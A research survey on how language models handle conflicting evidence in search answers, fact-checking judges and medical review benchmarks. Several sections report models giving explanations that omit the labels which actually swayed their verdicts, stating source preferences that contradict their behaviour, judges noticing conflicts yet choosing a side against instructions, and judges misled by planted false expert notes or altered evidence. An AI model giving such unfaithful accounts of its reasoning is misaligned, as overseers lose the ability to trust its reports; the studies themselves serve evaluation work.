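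The rule for conflicting opinions or research results is the most debatable. It requires a neutral summary for both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" That suits the first question, but on the second, several good trials might contradict one poor one, and a summary that gave both sides equal standing would hide that one side has stronger evidence. An answer can therefore meet this standard even if the model hasn't weighed the evidence, although the reader would at least learn that the studies disagree.

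### How often models do it unprompted

Cattan and colleagues first tested whether five models from 2024 and 2025 could recognise the types. They gave each model the definitions, with one or two examples of each type, and asked it to classify the search results for every query. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 65.3% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 60.5%, GPT-4o 59.2%, Gemma 3 27B 53.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B 53.1%. A model that always chose "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

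The researchers then had models answer the queries with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention the types. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer did what its type required, and agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 examples. The share of suitable answers ranged from 59.4% for Gemma 3 27B to 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, which reasons before answering.

The results differed greatly between types. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode answered suitably for 83.3% of queries with complementary information, 78.4% of those without conflict, and 74.2% of those with outdated or false information, but only 36.2% of those with conflicting opinions or research results. The judge's errors can't explain a gap that large unless they were concentrated in this one type. When the prompt named the correct type, the model wrote a balanced summary in 87.9% of these cases, so it was able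 to write one but usually didn't by default.

The researchers read 40 of this model's unsuitable answers and found two opposite kinds of error. When the pages contained conflicting opinions, the model gave only one view or strongly favoured one of several. When the pages agreed or some were out of date, it often expressed doubt or listed several possible answers. One unsuitable answer in the dataset, about how many people had visited the International Space Station, treated a figure of 258 from May 2022 as conflicting with another page's "over 260". A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified the lower figures as older. Readers therefore can't tell whether the pages agree from how cautious or confident an answer sounds.

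*WikiContradict*, a 2024 benchmark built from real contradictions in Wikipedia, found the same weakness in five models, based on more than 3,500 human judgements of their answers. All five struggled to reflect the contradiction when given both passages, especially when the conflict was implicit and took some reasoning to notice.

Checking whether an answer mentions a conflict is also a crude test, because an answer may mention one disagreement and omit another. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) proposes a finer measure for questions with several answers. A language model lists the distinct answers in a response and picks out the pairs that conflict. The researchers then calculate

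$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{conflicts in the passages that the response covers}}{\text{all conflicts in the passages}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{conflicts in the response that are also in the passages}}{\text{all conflicts in the response}}$$

Suppose someone asks when two films came out, and the passages disagree about both dates. A response gives both possible dates for the first film but only one for the second, so it reports one of the two real conflicts and its recall is 1/2. It also wrongly treats the two films' dates as contradicting each other, so only one of the two conflicts it reports is real, and its precision is also 1/2. A yes-or-no test of whether the response mentions a conflict would give it full marks.

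### ConflictScore

Liu and colleagues compute ConflictScore by having a language model split an answer into small factual claims. The model then compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Partial support counts as support.

Let *D*⁺ be the documents that support a claim and *D*⁻ those that contradict it. The first version of the score, CS-C, is the share of claims with at least one document in each set. The second, CS-R, is the average over all claims of

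$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

In an invented example, an answer has three claims. Four documents support the first claim and none contradicts it, so its ratio is 0. One document supports the second and one contradicts it, for a ratio of 0.5. Nine support the third and one contradicts it, for a ratio of 0.1. CS-C is 2/3, because two of the three claims have evidence on both sides. CS-R is 0.2, which reflects how lopsided the third disagreement is.

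Lower scores are better. The wording of a claim affects which documents contradict it. In the vaccination example from Perplexity, two documents support the claim that everyone should get vaccinated and two contradict it. If the claim mentions exceptions, such as people with severe allergies, all four documents support at least part of it and the score no longer reflects the conflict.

A low CS-C doesn't prove that an answer is sound. If every document contradicts a claim, CS-C records no conflict because nothing supports the claim, whereas CS-R gives a ratio of 1. Both versions also count a conspiracy website and a health agency equally, so they can penalise an answer for rightly ignoring a bad source.

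Liu and colleagues used the score to test three models on 100 sets of conflicting passages from ConflictingQA. The models had to write a three-paragraph report about the main subject of each question. One prompt simply asked for the report, a second added brief advice to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed. The average CS-C was:

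| Model | Plain request | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims in a typical report had documents both for and against them, and instructions to be careful made almost no difference. The disagreements were usually lopsided. With the plain request, GPT-5.4-Mini had a CS-R of 0.146, which means that for the half of its claims with conflicting evidence, opposing documents were on average at most about 28% of those that took a side.

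These results don't show that half of each report misled the reader, because the software may overcount conflicts. Suppose a report says that one study found a higher risk of cancer and another found no increase. A reader would call that balanced, but if the software splits it into two claims, it may count each as conflicted. The detailed rules encouraged this kind of sentence, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the rules didn't help more. They call the results suggestive rather than conclusive. To settle the question, someone would have to read the reports and count how many left out the other side.

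### Finding a conflict on request

Models do much better when asked to look for a conflict. In Naphade's tests on GroupQA, models detected conflicts over 89.8% of the time and matched documents to the answers they supported over 76.2% of the time. They made more matching mistakes when the documents were heavily one-sided.

The first figure needs some caution because every GroupQA question has documents on both sides, so a model that always reported a conflict would have scored perfectly. A useful detector must also recognise when the documents agree.

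Liu and colleagues tested whether models can detect conflicting evidence and recognize when there is none, using 1,280 claims with conflicting evidence and 1,013 without. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90.1% of the conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 97.7% of the other claims. On the portion from ConflictingQA, it detected 93.5% of the conflicts but correctly found no conflict in only 83.5% of the 79 claims without one.

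The researchers examined 50 of the remaining errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the datasets rather than to the model. In another 11, a document contradicted itself. One page, for example, reported that cats may be able to read human emotions but ended by denying there was any evidence for this.

Gemini 3.5 Flash also had an easier task than a model that writes an answer. It compared one claim with one document at a time, and a fixed rule combined the labels, so it never had to detect that two documents disagreed. The models that wrote answers and reports had to process all the documents at once, detect the disagreement and include it in their text. Because the models and tasks differ, the difference between their success rates wouldn't measure how often a model detects a conflict but leaves it out. Still, someone who wants to know whether the documents disagree will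 probably learn more by asking directly than by looking for signs of doubt in the answer.

### Declining to choose

A model can also acknowledge a conflict by declining to answer. One version of the test in *Whose Facts Win?* let models choose "Can't be answered" instead of either table's value. That is the right choice when neither table has a source, since nothing in the input favours either value.

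Seven of the 13 models gave the option to abstain an average probability below 3%. The highest figures were 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, 46.2% for Qwen2.5 14B and 43.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models abstained more in some families, but not in OLMo 2, where the 7B and 32B versions both gave the option 0.2%.

Naming a source for each table barely changed the probability of abstaining in most models, even though it gives them a reason to choose and so should usually make them abstain less. The probability fell to 45.8% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 20.0% to 9.5% for Gemma 3 27B, but it rose from 29.8% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5 72B. In the models where it didn't fall, a lack of information about the sources was not the main reason for abstaining.

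The figures are probabilities for a multiple-choice option, and a model that writes freely might mention both values. That would be more useful than "Can't be answered", because the reader would know both candidates and could look for a better record.

### Asking a model what influenced it

Even when an answer reports a disagreement fairly, the reader may want to know why the model chose one side. The obvious way to find out is to ask the model, and researchers can check its explanation by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes.

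The ratings that Wan and colleagues collected from their 2023 models barely predicted win rates. Each model rated single passages from one to five. The researchers first showed it examples of a "one" and a "five" from a study of human judgements, because the ratings tended to be too high without them. They then weighted each possible rating by its probability and averaged them.

The ratings may still have been accurate. The model was asked how "credible" the source was, and it can favor a less credible passage that addresses the question more directly. A model might judge credibility reasonably well and then make little use of that judgement when it answers. Either way, an overseer can't use the ratings to tell which passage will decide the answer.

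Naphade put a more direct question to Llama-3.1-70B. After showing it all the documents on a GroupQA question, Naphade asked which one would have the most impact if removed. To find the true answer, Naphade removed each document in turn and measured how far the probability of "Yes" moved. The most influential document is the one with the largest

$$\big|P(\text{Yes}\mid q,D\setminus\{d_j\})-P(\text{Yes}\mid q,D)\big|$$

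where *D* is the full set of documents and *d*ⱼ is the one left out. In an invented case, the probability of "Yes" is 70% with all the documents, 68% without the first, 45% without the second and 74% without the third. The second document is the most influential, and a model that named another would be wrong.

Llama named the right document on 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would succeed roughly 11% of the time, so its replies were better than chance but usually wrong.

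The test is stricter than it looks. GroupQA's documents changed Llama's answers on few questions, and when no document has much influence, the difference between the two most influential ones may be trivial. Redundant documents cause another problem. Suppose two pages make the same argument and together raise the probability of "Yes" from 40% to 80%, but either page alone would raise it to 79%. Removing one lowers the probability by only one percentage point, so a third page with little influence could rank above both. A fairer test would credit a model for naming a document whose influence was close to the largest, and would also remove documents in groups. Llama would probably score higher on such a test, but nobody has shown by how much.

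*Whose Facts Win?* compared models' stated preferences between sources with their actual choices between conflicting tables. To get the stated preferences, the models were asked questions such as whether "Melvidra News Press" or "Matthew Chen" was more credible, without any tables to read. The comparison covered 15 pairs of source types and 13 models. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference went in the same direction as the actual one and was significantly stronger. In 38 (19%), the model stated a significant preference for one type of source but significantly favoured the other when choosing between tables.

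Some exaggeration is to be expected, since a model asked only about two names has no other information to use. The reversals are harder to excuse, and they mostly affected models whose behaviour had been unusual. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were the only models that gave more weight to younger people than to older ones, but both favoured older people when asked. As a result, the models' stated preferences agreed with one another more than their behaviour did. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.77 for the stated preferences and 0.59 for the actual ones. An auditor who relied on asking models for their preferences would miss the models that behaved differently.

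### Reasons given with a verdict

All these questions are somewhat artificial, because people more often read the explanation that comes with an answer. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested such explanations in *The Silent Judge*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better response in 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and give a brief reason for each choice.

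The researchers added a sentence about the origin of each response, such as that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the labels. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it was labelled new and the other old, but only 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o also chose the first response more often when it was labelled as coming from an expert and the other from an unknown source (62%) than after those labels were swapped (44%).

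None of the reasons mentioned a label. The models justified their choices by clarity, completeness and similar qualities of the text.

For many pairs, a reason that mentions only the text may have been accurate, since the model would have chosen the same response regardless of the labels. But when the researchers changed only the labels, the share of first responses chosen fell from 72% to 42%, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed. In those cases, such a reason leaves out what made the difference. Some of the smaller effects, of 3 to 5 points, could be chance in a sample of 100.

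The prompt may have encouraged the models to leave out the date. It told them to consider correctness and clarity and asked for a brief reason, so a model that mentioned the date would have been reporting a factor outside its instructions. The requested format also put the choice before the reason, so the reason could justify the choice but not affect it. The experiment compared responses rather than retrieved passages, but search results often include names and dates, which also affect models' answers.

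Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Naphade had models answer a GroupQA question and then reason step by step about the evidence. On average, the probability of "Yes" shifted by less than half a percentage point. Increases and decreases can cancel out in this average, but the probabilities before and after the reasoning were also closely correlated. Naphade concludes that the reasoning mostly rationalised an answer the model had already reached. This conclusion fits the experiment, where models answered first, but may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

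### What a citation shows

Search systems usually attach citations to their answers, and a reader may take these as the model's reasons. A citation is a claim that a page supports a sentence. The reader can check that by opening the page, but a page can support an answer without having caused it.

An answer can cite its sources accurately and still handle a conflict between them badly. One answer to the *Prison Break* question says that the season premiered on 4 April 2017, citing one page, and then that it was released on 30 May, citing another. Each sentence matches its source, but the answer as a whole is confused. Across the models that Cattan and colleagues tested with the ordinary prompt, the search results supported 90.5% to 98.5% of the factual sentences, but only 59.4% to 68.3% of the answers handled the conflict suitably. An answer can also leave out the pages on one side of a dispute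 and still have every citation correct.

A model may also give an answer for reasons other than what the cited page says. Suppose a model answers that aspartame isn't linked to cancer and cites the Reuters article. It may have learned that answer in training, favored the article because it was the top result, or relied on three copies of a reassuring press release that it didn't cite. The reader would see the same sentence and citation in each case.

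Distinguishing these explanations requires running the system again with the evidence changed. If the answer stays the same without the Reuters article, the article wasn't necessary, though it might still have been enough to produce the answer by itself. If the answer changes when the same pages appear in a different order, the content of the cited page can't be the whole reason. When Qwen3-8B reversed its answer about exercise and cholesterol, it could have accurately cited the page that agreed with each answer.

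## Model judges giving verdicts on mixed evidence

A model judge receives a claim or another system's answer, along with some evidence, and usually has to return one verdict from a fixed list. It therefore has less room to mention that documents disagree than a model that can write a paragraph in reply to a question. If the list contains only "supported" and "refuted", the judge has to choose one of them however mixed the evidence is. A person or a program then acts on the verdict, perhaps by attaching a warning to a post or marking a test answer wrong.

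### A verdict for evidence that points both ways

AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, allows four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". "Not enough evidence" means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, so a better search might help. The conflicting label covers claims with substantial evidence on both sides, as well as claims that are literally true but mislead by leaving out context.

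One claim in AVeriTeC is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people, but it also indicates that wearing an N-95 mask for a long time could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. AVeriTeC therefore labels the claim as conflicting. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave the claim and its evidence to a panel of three models, which returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

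The dataset's label is debatable. Too much carbon dioxide isn't the same as too little oxygen, and a careful reader might call the claim false while noting a concern about some patients. No single label expresses that answer, because "refuted" leaves out the concern about those patients and "conflicting" could suggest that the question is unsettled for everyone.

### How often judges chose a side

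Xu used 285 AVeriTeC claims, of which 150 were labelled conflicting, 50 supported, 50 refuted and 35 "not enough evidence". The judges read the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a poor search can't explain why a judge ignored one side. Xu calls it "cherry-pick override" when a judge returns "supported" or "refuted" for a claim labelled conflicting.

The prompt listed four situations that call for the verdict "conflicting", instructed the judge not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples, all with the verdict "conflicting". A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini still chose a side by majority vote on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%).

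Xu then tested four newer models one at a time, with their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Xu also tried a neutral prompt that named the four verdicts and explained each in a clause. In the table, the last two columns come from the detailed prompt:

| Judge | Chose a side on conflicting claims, detailed prompt | Chose a side on conflicting claims, neutral prompt | Chose a side on "not enough evidence" claims | Correct on supported and refuted claims |
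|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% | 79.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral prompt is probably closer to ordinary use, since few developers would write instructions that favor one label so strongly. With this prompt, every judge chose a side on about three in five of the conflicting claims.

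The detailed prompt seems to have caused more false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims. Xu writes that it led to fewer, but the published figures appear to show 2 to 15 more per 100 claims than under the neutral prompt. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the detailed prompt prevented 51 errors on the 150 conflicting claims and apparently added 9 on the 100 one-sided ones, which is still an improvement if the two kinds of error matter equally.

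Besides failing to report some conflicts, the judges chose a side on many claims that called for "not enough evidence", though with only 35 such claims the rates are imprecise. Xu repeated the test on VitaminC-Mixed, which pairs a supporting sentence with a refuting one. There, the four judges chose a side on 24% to 38% of the conflicting claims, and three of them did so even more often when the evidence was insufficient. However, many of the paired sentences come from Wikipedia before and after an edit, so following the newer one may sometimes have been right.

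### Majority votes and confidence

Majority voting didn't solve the problem. When Xu removed the conflicting label from the list, the panel chose a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims, compared with 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. On VitaminC-Mixed, voting made no difference.

With all four labels available, Xu had complete votes for 27 of the panel's 28 errors. All three judges chose the same side in 14 of these, and in the other 13 one judge declined to choose a side and was outvoted. One of those 13 claims was that waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace. According to the evidence, this is false as a general rule, but police in Northern Ireland treat some displays of flags as a public-order matter. One judge answered "conflicting" and the other two "refuted", so the panel returned "refuted", with no indication that a judge had dissented.

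Xu also tried having the panel return "conflicting" whenever any judge did. This reduced errors on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered the panel's accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

The panel's confidence was little help in finding the errors. It averaged 0.90 when the panel wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it chose correctly. Withholding every "supported" or "refuted" verdict with confidence below 0.90 would have caught 12 of the 28 errors but lowered accuracy on the one-sided claims from 78% to 65%.

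### Noticing a conflict and choosing anyway

Xu tested whether the judges had missed the conflicts by showing them the same claims and evidence in a new session, without their earlier verdicts. Each judge had to say whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When they had correctly chosen a side, they reported both in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively. The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance, because they often found no conflict in claims they had earlier labelled conflicting.

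In another test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before they gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra now chose a side on only 27 of the conflicting claims, but in 18 of those it had listed evidence against the side it chose. Its false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims rose from 9% to 20%.

Xu concludes that these two judges could detect the conflict but that this often didn't affect their verdicts. One possible reason, which Xu mentions but didn't test, is that training rewards a confident guess over admitting uncertainty.

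A judge that finds evidence on both sides and still answers "refuted" may have weighed the evidence and found one side stronger, as Bayes' rule would require. Almost any claim has some evidence for and against it, so mixed evidence alone doesn't leave a claim unsettled. But Xu's prompt told the judges to report such conflicts, not resolve them, so they broke an instruction. The study doesn't show how often they chose the wrong side.

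It is also unclear how many of the 150 claims deserve the conflicting label. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well on verdicts overall (a kappa of 0.619), but the dataset gives no separate figure for this label. Xu had two people review 20 claims under the same written rules. One picked three as real conflicts that a judge should preserve, and the other picked two different ones. In a separate check, one person found 9 of the 20 claims too vague to be clearly true or false, for example because they gave no date or used a word such as "unfair". Xu therefore describes all the error rates as disagreements with the dataset's labels, not as mistakes that people have confirmed.

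Verdicts can differ even between runs of the same named model. When a different hosting service ran gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt and claims, 22% of its verdicts changed.

### Evidence that someone has altered

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) also used AVeriTeC's four verdicts, with claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian. It can't show how well models use the label for conflicting evidence, because it groups that label with "not enough evidence" and counts only "refuted" as a correct verdict. It does show how strongly an article's content can affect a verdict.

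Shah gave fact-checking articles to two small models after another model had removed any sentence that stated the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B reached 80.0% accuracy on the English claims. After Shah changed details in many of the sentences most relevant to the claim, accuracy fell to 16.8%. Deleting relevant sentences reduced accuracy less than altering them.

Some of that fall may reflect correct behaviour. The model's instructions were to base its reasoning on the evidence supplied, and an altered article may no longer refute the claim. A judge that follows the evidence faithfully can be misled by false evidence unless something else in its input or training reveals the alteration.

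Llama's accuracy also depended on the language of the claims. On Romanian claims with unaltered evidence, it was 17.9%, and it rose to 50.5% when Shah had the claims translated into English. Someone who tests a judge only in English could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy in other languages.

### A reference that contradicts the judge's knowledge

Judges often grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 models would still grade by the reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon in the reference with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

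Each judge then graded two answers, one that matched the reference and one that didn't. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. One that ignored a swapped reference and relied on correct knowledge would score 0%, because it would reject the matching answer and accept the other one. These are the results for five of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Original reference | Plausible wrong reference | Unrelated wrong reference |
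|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 77.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 72.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 78.8% | 36.2% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference. Apart from the conflict, the task was easy, since the judge only had to check whether two names were the same.

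SciQ produced the largest losses for most judges. With unrelated references, Llama 3.3 70B lost 59.8 points on SciQ and 13.5 on PopQA. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness doesn't disappear in more capable judges. Larger models weren't consistently better, which supports this conclusion, but GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset, and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B did much better than the ordinary one.

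When the researchers tested wrong references that matched a judge's own mistaken answer, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. So the judges could do the task, and had trouble only when the reference contradicted the answer they would have given on their own. Accuracy fell more when the swapped name was famous, and less on questions about facts that change quickly.

On SciQ, asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning reduced its loss with plausible references from 22.0 to 17.8 points, but increased its loss with unrelated ones from 48.7 to 66.2.

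GPT-4o seemed much more likely to abandon its beliefs in the study by Wu and colleagues, which used altered web pages. Part of the difference may be that a reference is a bare name or term, with no surrounding text to make it believable. GPT-4o was also answering questions in that study, not grading answers.

### When a judge should override the reference

When "correct" means matching the reference, a judge that overrides the reference makes an error. The reference may be newer than the judge's training data, or the test may use invented facts to check whether a system follows its documents. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should apply the reference it receives, even when it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge.

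A person who wants to know whether an answer is true may prefer a judge that questions the reference, because references contain mistakes. Suppose references are right 95% of the time, a judge's own answers are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them must be right, the odds in favour of the reference are

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.20}{0.05\times 0.80}=4.75,$$

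which is a probability of 83%. But if the question concerns a basic fact that the judge gets right 99% of the time, the odds become

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.19,$$

and the reference has only a 16% chance of being right. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why stable scientific facts are a hard case. A judge that overrides a reference about such a fact may be failing Lee and colleagues' test for a reason that would serve it well on a dataset with accidental mistakes.

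A model judge shouldn't silently override the reference answer. If it does, the label "incorrect" could mean either that the answer didn't match the reference or that the judge disagreed with the reference. The judge could instead grade against the reference as instructed and separately report that the reference looks wrong, so that a person can check it.

### A false expert note to a judge with tools

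Some judges can run code, query databases and open files to check another system's work, so they should have less need to rely on what others tell them. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this by adding a sentence to the judge's prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and concluded that it had failed, or that it had succeeded.

In one case, a model judged whether an AI agent had succeeded in moving 200 customer records into a database. When no expert's opinion was included, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there and answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.99. When a note was added that an expert had verified that the task had failed, the judge ran much the same checks and found the same 200 rows. It acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but answered "no" with a confidence of 0.70 and explained that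 it was deferring to the expert.

The two figures are confidences in opposite answers. Read as probabilities, they mean that the judge's probability that the task had succeeded fell from 99% to 30%, and the odds from 99 to about 0.43. Bayes' rule would justify this drop only if the note were about 231 times as likely after a failure as after a success. A note from an expert who is right 95% of the time would be 19 times as likely after a failure, which would leave the probability of success at 84%.

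Brown and colleagues ran the test with four judges on about 980 pieces of work from five datasets, including database, file and programming tasks. Each judge assessed the work three times without the note and three times with it, and the researchers used the majority verdict. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published counts:

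| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The effect also varied greatly between tasks. The note overturned 3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but 77% (36 of 47) of Qwen3-235B's on one set of database tasks.

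All four judges were more likely to change wrong verdicts than correct ones, so they weren't simply following the note. Their accuracy fell partly because the supposed expert's note always contradicted the judge and was therefore true only when the judge had been wrong, which was 24% to 30% of the time. A real reviewer would probably be right more often, so deferring to one could raise accuracy. The judges had no information about this expert's record, but in cases like the database migration they had direct evidence that the note was false.

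The judges still changed 8% of their correct verdicts after a much weaker note, from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought it might be incomplete or, in other cases, complete.

The researchers had other models compare the judges' records with and without the note to find out what went wrong. In 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. The open-weight judges more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to change the verdict. These percentages are approximate because models made the classifications.

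The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they had taken more steps to investigate. This doesn't prove that investigating made them more suggestible, since difficult cases probably require more steps and also leave more room for doubt.

The wording of a note to the judge made a large difference. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a failed piece of work contained. When a note asserted that every kind was present, the model marked about 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked. When the note said that an expert had flagged the same errors but that the judge should verify them, the model marked 22%. A team that passes a reviewer's comments to a judge would therefore do better to phrase them as things to check.

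### Records that leave something out

An incomplete record can also mislead a judge. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, where newer documents often replace older ones. The judge had to check an answer that cited a document for a particular date. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited document and a newer one, and had to work out whether the newer one had already replaced it.

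In some versions, the judge also saw an entry from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements, so that the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges caught far fewer of those 24 errors with the record than without it:

| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
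|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Gemini could infer almost every replacement from the documents, but it stopped reporting them when the record listed the status as "in force". Changing the status to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, didn't solve the problem.

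Shah and colleagues had more success when they described the entry as an unverified note or warned that the record was incomplete. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude then caught most of the errors they had been missing, though Claude's improvement could be due to chance. The models also raised more false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. When the models had only the texts, every document they wrongly flagged in this way had almost the same title as the newer one, so even a judge that reads the documents may be relying on how similar they look.

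## Weighing scientific and medical studies that disagree

Two medical trials can disagree even if both teams measured carefully and reported honestly. A reviewer has to estimate the effect from both trials together, which takes more than picking the better passage. Cochrane, a non-profit, publishes systematic reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a question and work out what they show as a whole. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave models the same studies the reviewers had used and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'.

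### What reviewers do with two trials

One of the reviews covers two trials of Shanchol, an oral cholera vaccine. At two years, the vaccinated group's risk of cholera was 0.24 times the placebo group's in the 2013 trial and 0.55 times in the 2015 trial. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.19 to 0.30 and 0.41 to 0.74, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The reviewers averaged the logarithms of the two ratios, giving each trial the weight

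$$w_i=\frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}_i^2+\tau^2}$$

Here SE is the trial's standard error, which measures its imprecision, and τ² estimates how much the true effect varies from one trial to another. With standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15 and a τ² of 0.33, the weights are almost equal, at 50.8% and 49.2%. The combined ratio is 0.36, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81. If the reviewers had assumed that the vaccine worked equally well in both trials, τ² would be zero, the 2013 trial would get 65% of the weight, and the interval would be much narrower, from 0.27 to 0.38.

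The 2015 trial had about 105,000 participants and the 2013 trial about 64,000, but the smaller trial gave a more precise estimate. Precision also depends on how many participants fall ill and how the researchers assign participants to groups.

The formula can't determine whether a trial belongs in the average. A trial may be missing data on many of its participants, which can bias the result, or two trials may have measured different things under the same name. Reviewers judge this by reading the methods, then use the GRADE framework to rate the certainty of the evidence from high to very low. They rated the certainty of the two-year result for Shanchol as moderate.

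### MedEvidence

Polzak and colleagues took 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews and turned each into a question about how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The possible answers in their benchmark, MedEvidence, are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed some data but couldn't reach a firm conclusion, while "insufficient data" means that the studies had too little data on the comparison to analyse.

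The models received the studies behind each conclusion but not the review itself. They had the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and only the abstracts of the rest. The researchers kept a conclusion only if articles that reported the necessary figures carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

None of the 24 models, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, came close to matching the reviewers. DeepSeek V3 did best, answering 62.4% of the questions correctly (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Every model was wrong on 53 of the questions. Disagreement between studies was only part of the difficulty, since no model reached 60% even on questions that rested on a single study.

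Accuracy rose with model size up to about 70 billion parameters and then levelled off. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did worse than DeepSeek V3, while a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B did better than the ordinary one.

Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and most did worse. This is weak evidence that medical knowledge doesn't help, because the scoring marked an answer wrong unless it exactly matched one of the five labels. All four medical models gave a valid label less than 60% of the time, and OpenBioLLM 8B never gave one. Long inputs were also an obstacle, as HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, another medical model, gained 24.8 points when it read only abstracts.

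### Weak studies taken at face value

DeepSeek V3 and the reviewers disagreed on whether daily testing of pupils and staff who had been in contact with a Covid-19 case led to more infections than ten days of isolation. The reviewers called the effect uncertain, partly because staff test data were missing for 24% of the schools in one group and 17% in the other. Their confidence interval also included both an increase and a decrease. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" without mentioning the missing data, and it relied on a figure for symptomatic infections although the question covered all infections. All 24 models got the question wrong, even though they had access to the full article.

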